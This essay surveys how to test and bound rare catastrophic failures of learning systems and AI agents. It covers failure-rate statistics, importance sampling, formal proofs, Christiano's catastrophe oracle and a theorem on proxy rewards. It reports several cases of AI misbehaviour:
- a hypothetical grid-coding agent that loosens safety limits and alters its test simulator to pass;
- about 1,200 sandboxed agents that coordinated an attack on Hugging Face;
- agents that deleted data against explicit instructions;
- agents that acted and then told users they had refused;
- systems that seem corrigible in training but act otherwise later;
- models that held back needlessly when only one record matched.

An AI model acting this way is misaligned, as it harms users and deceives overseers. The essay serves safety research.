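YouTube can try a new policy on 5% of its traffic and withdraw it if viewers leave, but a company whose policy could wreck a machine or kill somebody needs most of its evidence before the policy goes into service. Much of that evidence will be test runs in which nothing went wrong, and it takes a great many of them to show that failures are rare.

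### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails on a fraction p of runs, independently, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs. Showing the same thing then takes about 4.7 million runs in total, with no second failure.

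The cutting machine needed an hourly risk of about one in a million to have a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 hours. Showing this with one machine would take three million hours, or about 340 years. The company could instead run 300 machines for 10,000 hours each, provided it lost none of them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The car maker would need at least 100 million miles of test driving for reasonable confidence, and about 300 million for 95% confidence.

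Estimating a failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. A failure rate of one in a million would therefore take about 100 million runs to estimate.

### When a million runs count as a thousand

The 3/n bound applies when each run is an independent draw from the conditions the policy will face in use. Suppose a company drives a car 1,000 times on each of 1,000 tracks, and whether the car crashes depends only on the track. A million runs without a crash then show only that fewer than 0.3% of tracks are dangerous, because runs after the first on each track add no information.

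Copies of one policy also share its flaws, so their failures may not be independent. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives the chance that at least one of N runs fails when each fails with probability F. It is 1 − (1 − F)^N if the runs are independent, and can be anywhere from F to NF, capped at 1, if they are not. For 100 runs at 1% each, the chance is 63% if the runs are independent, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 100% if they share an environment or a model.

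Choosing the policy with the fewest failures in testing also biases the result. If a team tests 100 policies for 3,000 runs each, and each policy's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, about five will show no failures by luck. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a policy for a simulated humanoid, and 36 of them never failed under random testing, so those tests could not be used to rank the 36.

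A retrained policy is a new policy, so strictly its count of failure-free runs starts again at zero. Engineers can argue that a change was too small to matter, but that argument depends on their understanding of the change rather than on the record. A policy that keeps learning in service keeps changing, so its count never really begins. A change in the surroundings also resets the count. The racing drone started losing once its track changed slightly, and any number of clean laps on the old track would have been poor evidence about its performance on the new one.

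### Benchmarks with a new robot every episode

Most published comparisons of safe-learning methods use simulated robots. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 environments. Each rewards the robot for doing a task and separately measures unsafe behaviour, and the layout changes at random every episode so that the learner can't memorise a safe path. In its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), unsafe behaviour includes exceeding a speed limit, entering a hazard area or touching a pillar. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that trains up to 200 times faster. One of its tasks counts it as unsafe for a spider-like robot to put a forbidden leg on the ground.

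These costs mostly measure how long a robot spends doing something its designers dislike. A robot usually passes if its average total cost per episode stays below 25. One that spends 20 steps in a hazard area every episode therefore passes, although it would be destroyed each time if the area were really deadly. Milosevic and colleagues note that the benchmark is designed around budgets for expected cumulative cost, whereas their own method concerns survival. The simulator also supplies a new robot after every episode, so one terrible episode barely changes the average.

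In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, none of seven safe-learning methods did best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. They scored each final policy on 128 episodes. A policy with no violations in those episodes could still have a violation rate of 2.3%.

On a driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's method earned a reward of 33.3, compared with 29.1 for the best earlier method within the cost limit of 25. Two simpler versions of their method had average costs of 19 and 21 but exceeded the limit in 29% and 33% of episodes, respectively.

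A policy can also violate its limits less often than another but by a larger amount. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two learners, A-Lag and Safe AD. With a simulated four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and Safe AD in 36%, but the average excess was about the same because A-Lag's overruns were twice as large. A-Lag's violation rate fell after the first episode in every environment. That improvement is useful if violations can be repaired, but it comes too late if the first one is a catastrophe.

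Tasks in which a failure ends the episode are closer to the real problem. In one, a four-legged robot has to avoid pitfalls, and Li and colleagues raised its average survival from 381 to 788 steps out of 1,000. That average means at least a fifth of episodes still ended in failure.

Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's reward and cost. Papers vary in what they report. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts the share of training episodes that broke the limit. Tomilin and colleagues give violations during training in an appendix, but their main scores describe the final policy. Even a low average over training can mean many violations. At a rate of one per 10,000 steps, a CRAX training run of 500 million steps would have 50,000 violations.

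### Making failures common on purpose

*Importance sampling* runs the policy mostly in conditions where it is likely to fail, and then corrects for having done so. If condition x has probability p(x) in service and q(x) in the tests, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × cᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of a test.

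Suppose one car trip in 10,000 is on ice, and the car crashes on 1% of icy trips and on no others, so the true crash rate is one in a million. If half of 10,000 test trips are on ice, each icy trip has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 icy trips end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. Testers would need about 50 million ordinary trips to see as many crashes.

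Now suppose the car also crashes on 5% of trips into a low sun, which are as common as icy ones. The true crash rate is then six in a million. The engineers didn't think of the sun, and their tests include a low sun on only one trip in a million. They have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing such a crash in their 10,000 tests. If they don't see one, they will again estimate one in a million. If they do see one, that single test has a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 1%.

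Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of tests that fail and D measures how unevenly the tests cover the different ways of failing. In the first version of the example, r is 0.5% and D is zero, which gives an error of about 14%. With the low sun, D is about 69,000. But engineers who estimate D from tests that contain only icy crashes will get zero, so the method looks most reliable exactly when it has missed something.

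Yang and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models, which choose their output partly at random and so might do something destructive once in a billion runs of the same prompt. They train a copy of the model to produce the event often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original, then sample from the copy and reweight the results to estimate the event's probability in the original. They tested more than 300 events on two fairly small models. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

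A factor of 16 is useful when there is no other estimate, but Yang and colleagues picked events whose true probability they could check, such as whether particular words appear. For an agent that might delete important data, they suggest steering the copy with a simpler signal, such as how likely it is to issue a delete command. If the agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, a copy trained on that signal could under-represent overwriting, just as the engineers' tests under-represented the low sun.

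### Searching for the inputs that fail

Engineers who only want to know whether a policy can fail don't need a representative sample of starting conditions. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition. Their search draws many random starts, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats this until the policy fails.

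The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough data for training such a predictor. In the median case, the simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier, weaker versions, which fell much more often. The search then found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. This took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with about 77 hours for random testing. On a driving task, the search found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

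The predictor can also supply the test distribution for importance sampling. The best choice is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × √f(x),

so if the policy is 100 times as likely to fail on ice as on a dry road, the tests should over-represent ice tenfold. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, this took 15,000 episodes for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car.

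This approach assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to how weaker versions failed. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new one, the predictor will steer the search away from it. A simpler search reruns the starting conditions that led to failures during training. It never found a failure for one of the humanoid policies, although that policy did fail elsewhere.

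Finding one failure in a search proves that the policy can fail, but not how often, as Yang and colleagues point out about prompts designed to provoke harmful output. If the search finds no failures, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the tests were not a random sample of service conditions.

### Building up from near misses

A rare failure often has less rare stages. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) splits the event into a chain, so that

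P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage).

Suppose a bearing must pass five temperature thresholds before it seizes, and has a 10% chance of reaching each of these six stages from the one before. The probability of a seizure is then one in a million. A simulator can save the runs that reach the first threshold, start new runs from there, save those that reach the second, and repeat this until some runs reach the seizure. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in total, the error is about 23% in the ideal case where the stages' errors are independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

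The method requires a measurement that rises as the system approaches failure. If a hidden crack can break the shaft at any temperature, cracks will be no more common in the saved runs than in ordinary ones, and the method won't reduce the number of runs needed to observe that failure. Uesato and colleagues rejected similar methods for their humanoid because they had only a yes-or-no signal. The method also needs a simulator, since nobody can restart 1,000 physical runs from the same overheated bearing.

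Other methods estimate the risk of failure by extrapolation, without producing the failure. The generalised Pareto fit does this for large losses, and Yang and colleagues describe earlier work that extrapolates the risk of rare behaviour to much larger numbers of queries. These methods need less data than a staged simulation, but they rely on the pattern continuing beyond anything observed.

### Proofs about a model

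*Formal verification* replaces test runs with a proof that the policy can't fail in a model of the system. One common approach is to look for a set of states S that contains every starting state and no failure, such that

next state (s, policy's action in s, disturbance) is in S

for every s in S and every disturbance the model allows. A system that starts in S then never leaves it.

For example, one rule runs the cutting machine fast below 70 degrees and slow otherwise. In the shield's model of the bearing, temperatures move in steps of ten degrees and an hour of fast running adds at most 20, so this rule never lets the bearing exceed 80 degrees, ten degrees short of danger. The set of temperatures up to 80 degrees therefore meets the condition. This proves that the rule is safe in the model for any number of hours, which no number of clean runs could prove.

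A proof that a policy is safe fails if its model of the system is wrong. If the model omits that fast running on a hot day can add 30 degrees, a bearing at 60 degrees can reach 90, and the proof doesn't hold that day. Large systems can also have too many states to check one by one. A machine with ten sensors that can each show 100 values has 10²⁰ possible states. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes both verification and the search for individual failures as limited in scale and in the kinds of system they can represent. It proposes an importance-sampling estimate with a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee has two probabilities, one for how often the system fails and one for how likely it is that the random sample was misleading.

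### The chance of failure at each attempt

A failure rate per run depends on how long the runs are. AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in steps, often get a fixed number of attempts, so a rate measured over 10 attempts may not predict the rate over 100. Bouke therefore estimates a *hazard*, the chance of an event at each attempt given that the run is still going. Plaut and colleagues define the risk of catastrophe at each step in the same way.

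In Bouke's model a run can end because the agent completes the task, because it stops safely, or because it does something outside its permitted limits. The last of these may be repairable, but the arithmetic is the same for a catastrophe. If the three have constant hazards s, g and e, and h is their sum, the chance of overstepping within K attempts is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The table applies this to an agent with a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each attempt.

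| Situation | Completes, per attempt | Stops safely, per attempt | Oversteps within 10 attempts | Oversteps eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task is possible | 5% | 4.9% | 0.65% | 1% |
| Task is impossible | 0 | 4.9% | 0.80% | 2% |
| Task is impossible and the agent never gives up | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 100% |

A test with 10 attempts could hardly distinguish these situations, although the third is certain to end badly if nobody limits the attempts. Under the formula, the operator can allow at most six attempts in the first situation to keep the risk below 0.5%. The formula assumes constant hazards, but an agent that knows it is running out of attempts may behave differently near the end.

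Bouke also splits the hazard of overstepping into the chance that the agent tries and the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. In one evaluation, 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action and 3 succeeded. Counting only the successes would hide how much depended on the barriers.

Current evaluations rarely record enough to estimate these quantities. Bouke audited 102 of them, published between January 2025 and September 2026:

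- 79 do not separate runs that used up their attempts from runs that failed. A run that reaches its limit is evidence of safety up to that point, and merging the two makes it impossible to count how many runs were still going at each attempt.
- 58 do not record safe stopping as an outcome.
- Only 23 distinguish, even partly, between an action that the environment blocked and one that took effect.
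- Only 20 publish complete step-by-step records.

None of the 102 evaluations provides everything needed for the full estimate. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because two readers agreed on what counted as an attempt in only half of a sample of 30. Their disagreement is understandable, since the evaluations use 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute.

### Training on too many catastrophes

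Reweighting could also help a learner before its final test. Researchers in AI alignment have proposed training on situations in which catastrophes are far too common, at a stage when failures do no harm because they happen in a simulator or an overseer merely evaluates the proposed action. The learner has to choose among K candidate policies, at least one of which never causes a catastrophe. A policy earns at most b in each situation, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is the tolerable risk. A standard bandit algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of trials proportional to

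K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ)/ε².

The trouble is the 1/τ, which may be a million or far more. Now suppose that somebody supplies a guess about where each policy's catastrophes happen. It can be wrong by a factor of a, meaning that it gives every catastrophic situation at least 1/a of its true share of that policy's catastrophes. The learner draws situations from the guess, reweights them and caps the penalty at a × (b + ε). The formula becomes

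K × (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ)/ε²,

which no longer contains τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 100 and a tolerable risk of one in a million, the squared term falls from 10¹² to about 12,000. This comparison flatters the proposal, because simply running a candidate policy until it has a long enough clean record takes a number of trials proportional to 1/τ, not to its square.

A second version drops the separate training stage and lets an opponent choose the situations. At each step, the learner decides whether to check its action with a harmless trial. Over T steps, both its regret and its number of checks grow roughly as T^(5/6), which is about 100,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. Its estimates of how often to check must never be too low and must not be much too high in total.

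The obvious objection is that someone has to supply the guess for every candidate policy. If the guess gives some kind of catastrophe zero probability, a is infinite and the guarantee disappears. According to the proposal, a good guess will probably be very hard to find. Engineers could probably list most of the ways a robot arm might hit a worker, but I doubt anyone could write such a list with much confidence for a new kind of system.

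### What the evidence could justify

Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment. If n representative tests produce no catastrophe, the risk over m further runs is at most about 3m/n, at 95% confidence. The tests therefore justify a deployment of about n/300 runs, so 300,000 tests are enough for 1,000 runs. The company can't safely gather the evidence for a longer deployment by using the policy in service. If the true rate of catastrophe equals the upper bound of 1 in 100,000 runs, another 300,000 runs have a 95% chance of including one.

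| Evidence | Decision it could support |
|---|---|
| A good benchmark score | Trying this method before others |
| A search that found a failure | Holding the policy back until engineers understand the failure |
| A search that found none | Moving on to more expensive tests |
| n clean runs in realistic conditions | About n/300 runs in service, at a 1% risk |
| Importance sampling or staged simulation | A longer deployment, if engineers know the main routes to failure |
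| A proof about a model | Treating one hazard as closed while the model's assumptions hold |
| Hazards per attempt | A limit on the number of attempts |

If the tests took place in a simulator, the bound applies to failures in the simulator, and the company needs separate evidence that the simulator resembles the plant.

A proof and a set of tests can establish more together than either can alone. The bearing is safe as long as an hour of fast running heats it by no more than 20 degrees, and a sensor can count the hours that exceed this limit. Such a breach usually does no damage, so engineers can run the machine and wait for one. If they see none in 3,000 hours, breaches are probably rarer than one in 1,000 hours. If a simulation then shows that fewer than one breach in 1,000 leads to a seizure, the risk of seizure is probably below one in a million per hour. Testing for seizures directly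 would take three million hours on the real machine to show the same thing. Neither figure accounts for failures such as a cracked shaft unless somebody thought to include them.

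## Can a system avoid catastrophes that its designers did not describe?

Penalties, cost limits and shields all require someone to define a catastrophe. A careful hazard analysis can identify more dangers, but nobody can show that the list is complete. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent works without such a list, but it is computable only for very simple sets of world-models.

### A judge instead of a list

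In *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), Paul Christiano proposes a judge who can recognise a catastrophe when shown one. Like Saunders and colleagues, he calls an event a catastrophe if it is unacceptable even once.

In Christiano's model, a learner acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of the learner's observations and actions. During training, an *oracle*, for instance a quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. The transcripts can be invented, so training can begin before the learner has controlled anything real. In a real episode there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano measures performance by the probability of failure and by the total reward if there is none.

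The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision and we could fairly expect it to handle the observations it received. Christiano also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The learner aims to earn about as much reward as the best such policy.

With unlimited questions to the oracle, this is simple. The training program runs the learner in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats this until it finds no more. But if a controller can receive ten different readings at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to try. Christiano therefore suggests a second program that acts as the environment and earns a reward for provoking a catastrophe. Before each real episode, the learner has to survive N games in a row against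 this opponent. Surviving 300 games shows, at 95% confidence, that the opponent wins at most 1% of the time, but not how the learner would do in situations the opponent never produces. Christiano sees serious problems with this method and doesn't expect it to work on its own.

In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that some policy is always safe. If the oracle judges only results and the environment can do anything computable, then some environment produces a catastrophe whatever the learner does, such as a meteorite hitting the factory. The designers have to limit what the environment can do, or the oracle has to judge the learner's decisions as well as the results. The commenter rmoehn replied that Christiano's two conditions already cover decisions. Shah answered that the method then prevents only catastrophes the learner could have foreseen, and the two agreed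 that the post should have made this clear. rmoehn also pointed out that a learner that had to prevent every catastrophe might spend most of its effort on remote dangers.

Shah also suggested that a *corrigible* system, one that lets people correct it, might avoid catastrophes without special training. Wei Dai replied that a system could seem corrigible throughout training and behave differently afterwards, so making it corrigible may itself require training on worst cases. Shah accepted this.

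An oracle makes the designers' task easier, because a person may recognise a danger in a transcript without having thought of it beforehand. But a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the learner. That team would need its own way of finding out what the learner is doing.

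### When only the result counts

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study rewards that assign a number to each outcome regardless of how the system brought it about. They call such rewards *consequentialist*. A designer can use one to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. A learner that imitates a person is instead judged on its actions.

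The designers have a true reward, between −1 and 1, but it is too complex to write down, so they give the system a fixed *proxy reward* instead. The system then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* V₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designers' wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
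- The *primordial value* V̄ is the best expected true reward when a system knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward chosen without any information about the designers' wishes. A very capable robot might rearrange the world to suit a random pattern.

In the setting of interest, V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. The safety threshold V† lies between them, and expected performance below it counts as catastrophic. Although this definition doesn't mention repair, an outcome can cover everything that happens from then on, in which case no later decision could repair it.

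The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company keeps the contemporary value, because people go on running the grid as before. Random actions are also unlikely to do much harm, because getting a code change accepted takes skill. Suppose the proxy rewards the agent for fewer outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both parts of the proxy improve, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

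Once the company had thought of changes to the limits and the simulator, it could forbid them. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix any one failure this way, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list.

### How much the designers would have to specify

Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that what the designers want is unrelated to what the system can attain. If the system's expected true reward is at least V†, the proxy must then contain at least

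(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − q))]

bits. Here q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that baseline. To find p, take the outcome that is easiest to attain. Then p is the chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable system aiming for that outcome would succeed.

The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so they have to provide this information for about 1/p alternatives. The table shows the result for a safety threshold of 0.5.

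| q | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 bytes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1,100 terabytes |

Companies often learn a proxy from people's choices between two alternatives. Each choice provides at most one bit of information, so collecting half a gigabyte would take at least four billion choices. For the grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes.

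That estimate seems too high. The theorem requires enough information to identify *some* safe outcome. This can be far less than a full description of one, because most details of a grid's logs don't affect safety.

The assumption that rewards are independent is a bigger weakness, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second theorem therefore sorts outcomes into groups with equal rewards, and p becomes the chance of reaching the easiest group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p stays just as small if the environment is deterministic and all the outcomes in a group are attainable under the same conditions. But an agent could reach a broad group such as "the agent changes nothing and people run the grid as before" in almost any environment, so p would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to a few bits. The theorem is therefore most worrying for tasks that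 have no group of roughly equally good outcomes that an agent can reliably reach.

### Too little knowledge or too much skill

In most research on safe learning, the system fails because it knows too little. The delivery robot, for example, takes the direct route because it hasn't learned how dangerous the crowd is, and better data would help. The coding agent has the wrong objective, and it can rig the tests only because it understands the simulator well enough to do so.

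Some earlier remedies therefore don't work here. A tail-risk objective makes the agent avoid the worst values of the proxy, but a rigged test produces a good value. A clean test record isn't evidence of safety if the agent can alter the test. An interlock or shield still works for the dangers it covers, provided the agent can't change it. Staying close to recorded behaviour also still works, and so does copying a mentor's actions, because a mentor such as a grid operator wouldn't loosen every limit.

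Marklund and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to limit how strongly the system optimises. It chooses among policies at random, with

probability of a policy ∝ starting probability × exp(λ × expected proxy reward),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. Lim and colleagues' rule has the same form. Suppose half the policies score 0 on the proxy, half score 1 and are really better, and one in a million exploits a loophole that scores 2 and causes a catastrophe.

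| λ | Chance of a better policy | Chance of the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 96% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The average proxy reward rises throughout the table, so designers who watched only the proxy would get no warning. Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designers provide, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the contemporary value, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". The proof requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality, and it gives no method for finding the right λ. In practice, companies keep a language model close to its original version during further training or stop the training early, but both measures also limit how useful the system can become.

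The other remedy, which the theorem doesn't cover, is to keep updating the objective. The designers can give feedback as they watch the system act, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its environment what the designers want. Feedback on a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it, so the system would have to ask its questions before acting.

It is also unclear whether today's systems maximise any fixed objective. Companies typically train a model with reinforcement learning for a limited time, then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective after deployment, although it might behave as if it were. They leave the question of when frozen models are safe to future work. Their theorem is therefore good evidence that some objectives are dangerous to maximise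 fully, but weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous.

### What language-model agents have destroyed

Language-model agents are a practical test, because people give them short instructions and access to tools that can delete files, send messages or make payments. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 that resembles the grid example. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some of the agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. Without being told to, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had set up, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which reported that the attackers had reached internal datasets and credentials.

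Most reported incidents are simpler:

- In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of the company SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The user had told it many times to make no changes without permission.
- Anthropic's agent Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club.
- A user told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant shortened its conversation history, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.
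- An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a file path wrong and deleted a user's home directory, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026).

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports complaints from three developers. One said the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. He recovered his files from backups, so his loss was not a catastrophe in the sense used here. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving files. Among the reports that showed whether the damage could be repaired, 40% involved full or partial permanent loss.

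People may have little time to intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code. At that rate, someone who took ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,700 files.

Wang and colleagues found 72 incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. Public reports are an uneven sample of incidents, and some are wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

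Companies can train against a failure once they know about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's own edits. OpenAI therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving them alone. OpenAI nevertheless found that its later model GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement is large, but the test covered a failure that was already known.

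### Rebuilding the accidents

Wang and colleagues tested whether newer models would repeat reported mistakes. They rebuilt 96 incidents in simulated environments and built control versions that usually differed only in lacking the suspected hazard. In the Replit case, a user asks the agent to fix a search function. The program's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work erases 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database.

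Five models from four companies made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and the choice of model explained 2%.

The agents rarely recognised the danger. In 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent had already seen evidence of the hazard but did not name it before acting. Wang and colleagues then tried different warnings on the incidents each model had repeated most often.

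| Change | Harmful runs, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Irrelevant note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

The most effective note, for example, was a warning to the agent that the tests would erase the live database. Someone who knew enough to write that note could also have moved the tests to another database.

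Asking for confirmation worked without such a note. When a simulated user approved only actions requested in the task, none of 135 runs caused harm. But with confirmation required, one model completed only 26% of its tasks, compared with 40% without any defence. A real user may also approve a harmful action by mistake.

### Do agents pause before an irreversible step?

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single irreversible tool and varied the information they received. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match that name. For 16 tasks of this type, the table shows how often agents acted without asking which match the user meant.

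| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Three of the newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 93% to 100% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, always opened the second record when the search's count included it. They are better at noticing a warning sign. But when the search gave only a note that other records might match, their caution usually kept them from acting even when there was just one matching record.

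No model can solve the case in the last row by being more attentive. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's searches return the same information whether there is one matching record or two, it will act without asking just as often when there are two as when there is one. An agent that always asked would be safe, but it would also ask needlessly whenever there was only one match. The hospital system that doesn't record allergies has the same problem.

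Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested a wider range of reasons to stop. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, such as a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, so that the agent should carry out one and should refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent passes only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. All 17 were older than the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' test.

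The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of such tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks where the user only wanted information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, the models acted and then told the user they had refused.

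### Listing what cannot be undone

Designers can also require approval for every irreversible action. They then have to predict only which actions can't be reversed, not which will be harmful. *POLAR* (2026) describes a program that blocks a tool call if it finds no acceptable way to undo its effects, but the program relies on a handwritten description of how to reverse each tool's effects.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, drafted such labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, using a five-point scale from no change to irreversible. They labelled 115 tools irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 new ratings, 75 matched the original labels and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count the possibility that someone else had already seen the change.

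Whether an action is reversible also depends on the situation. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later work. The recommended way to undo a commit in Git, a version-control program, failed to restore everything when a merge was in progress. A tool's reversibility label can therefore be correct in general but wrong for a particular call.

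Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 1,209 recorded harmless runs to see how often their system would have requested approval. It would have made 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run. A simple rule requiring approval before any change would have produced 1,895 requests, so the labels did not reduce interruptions.
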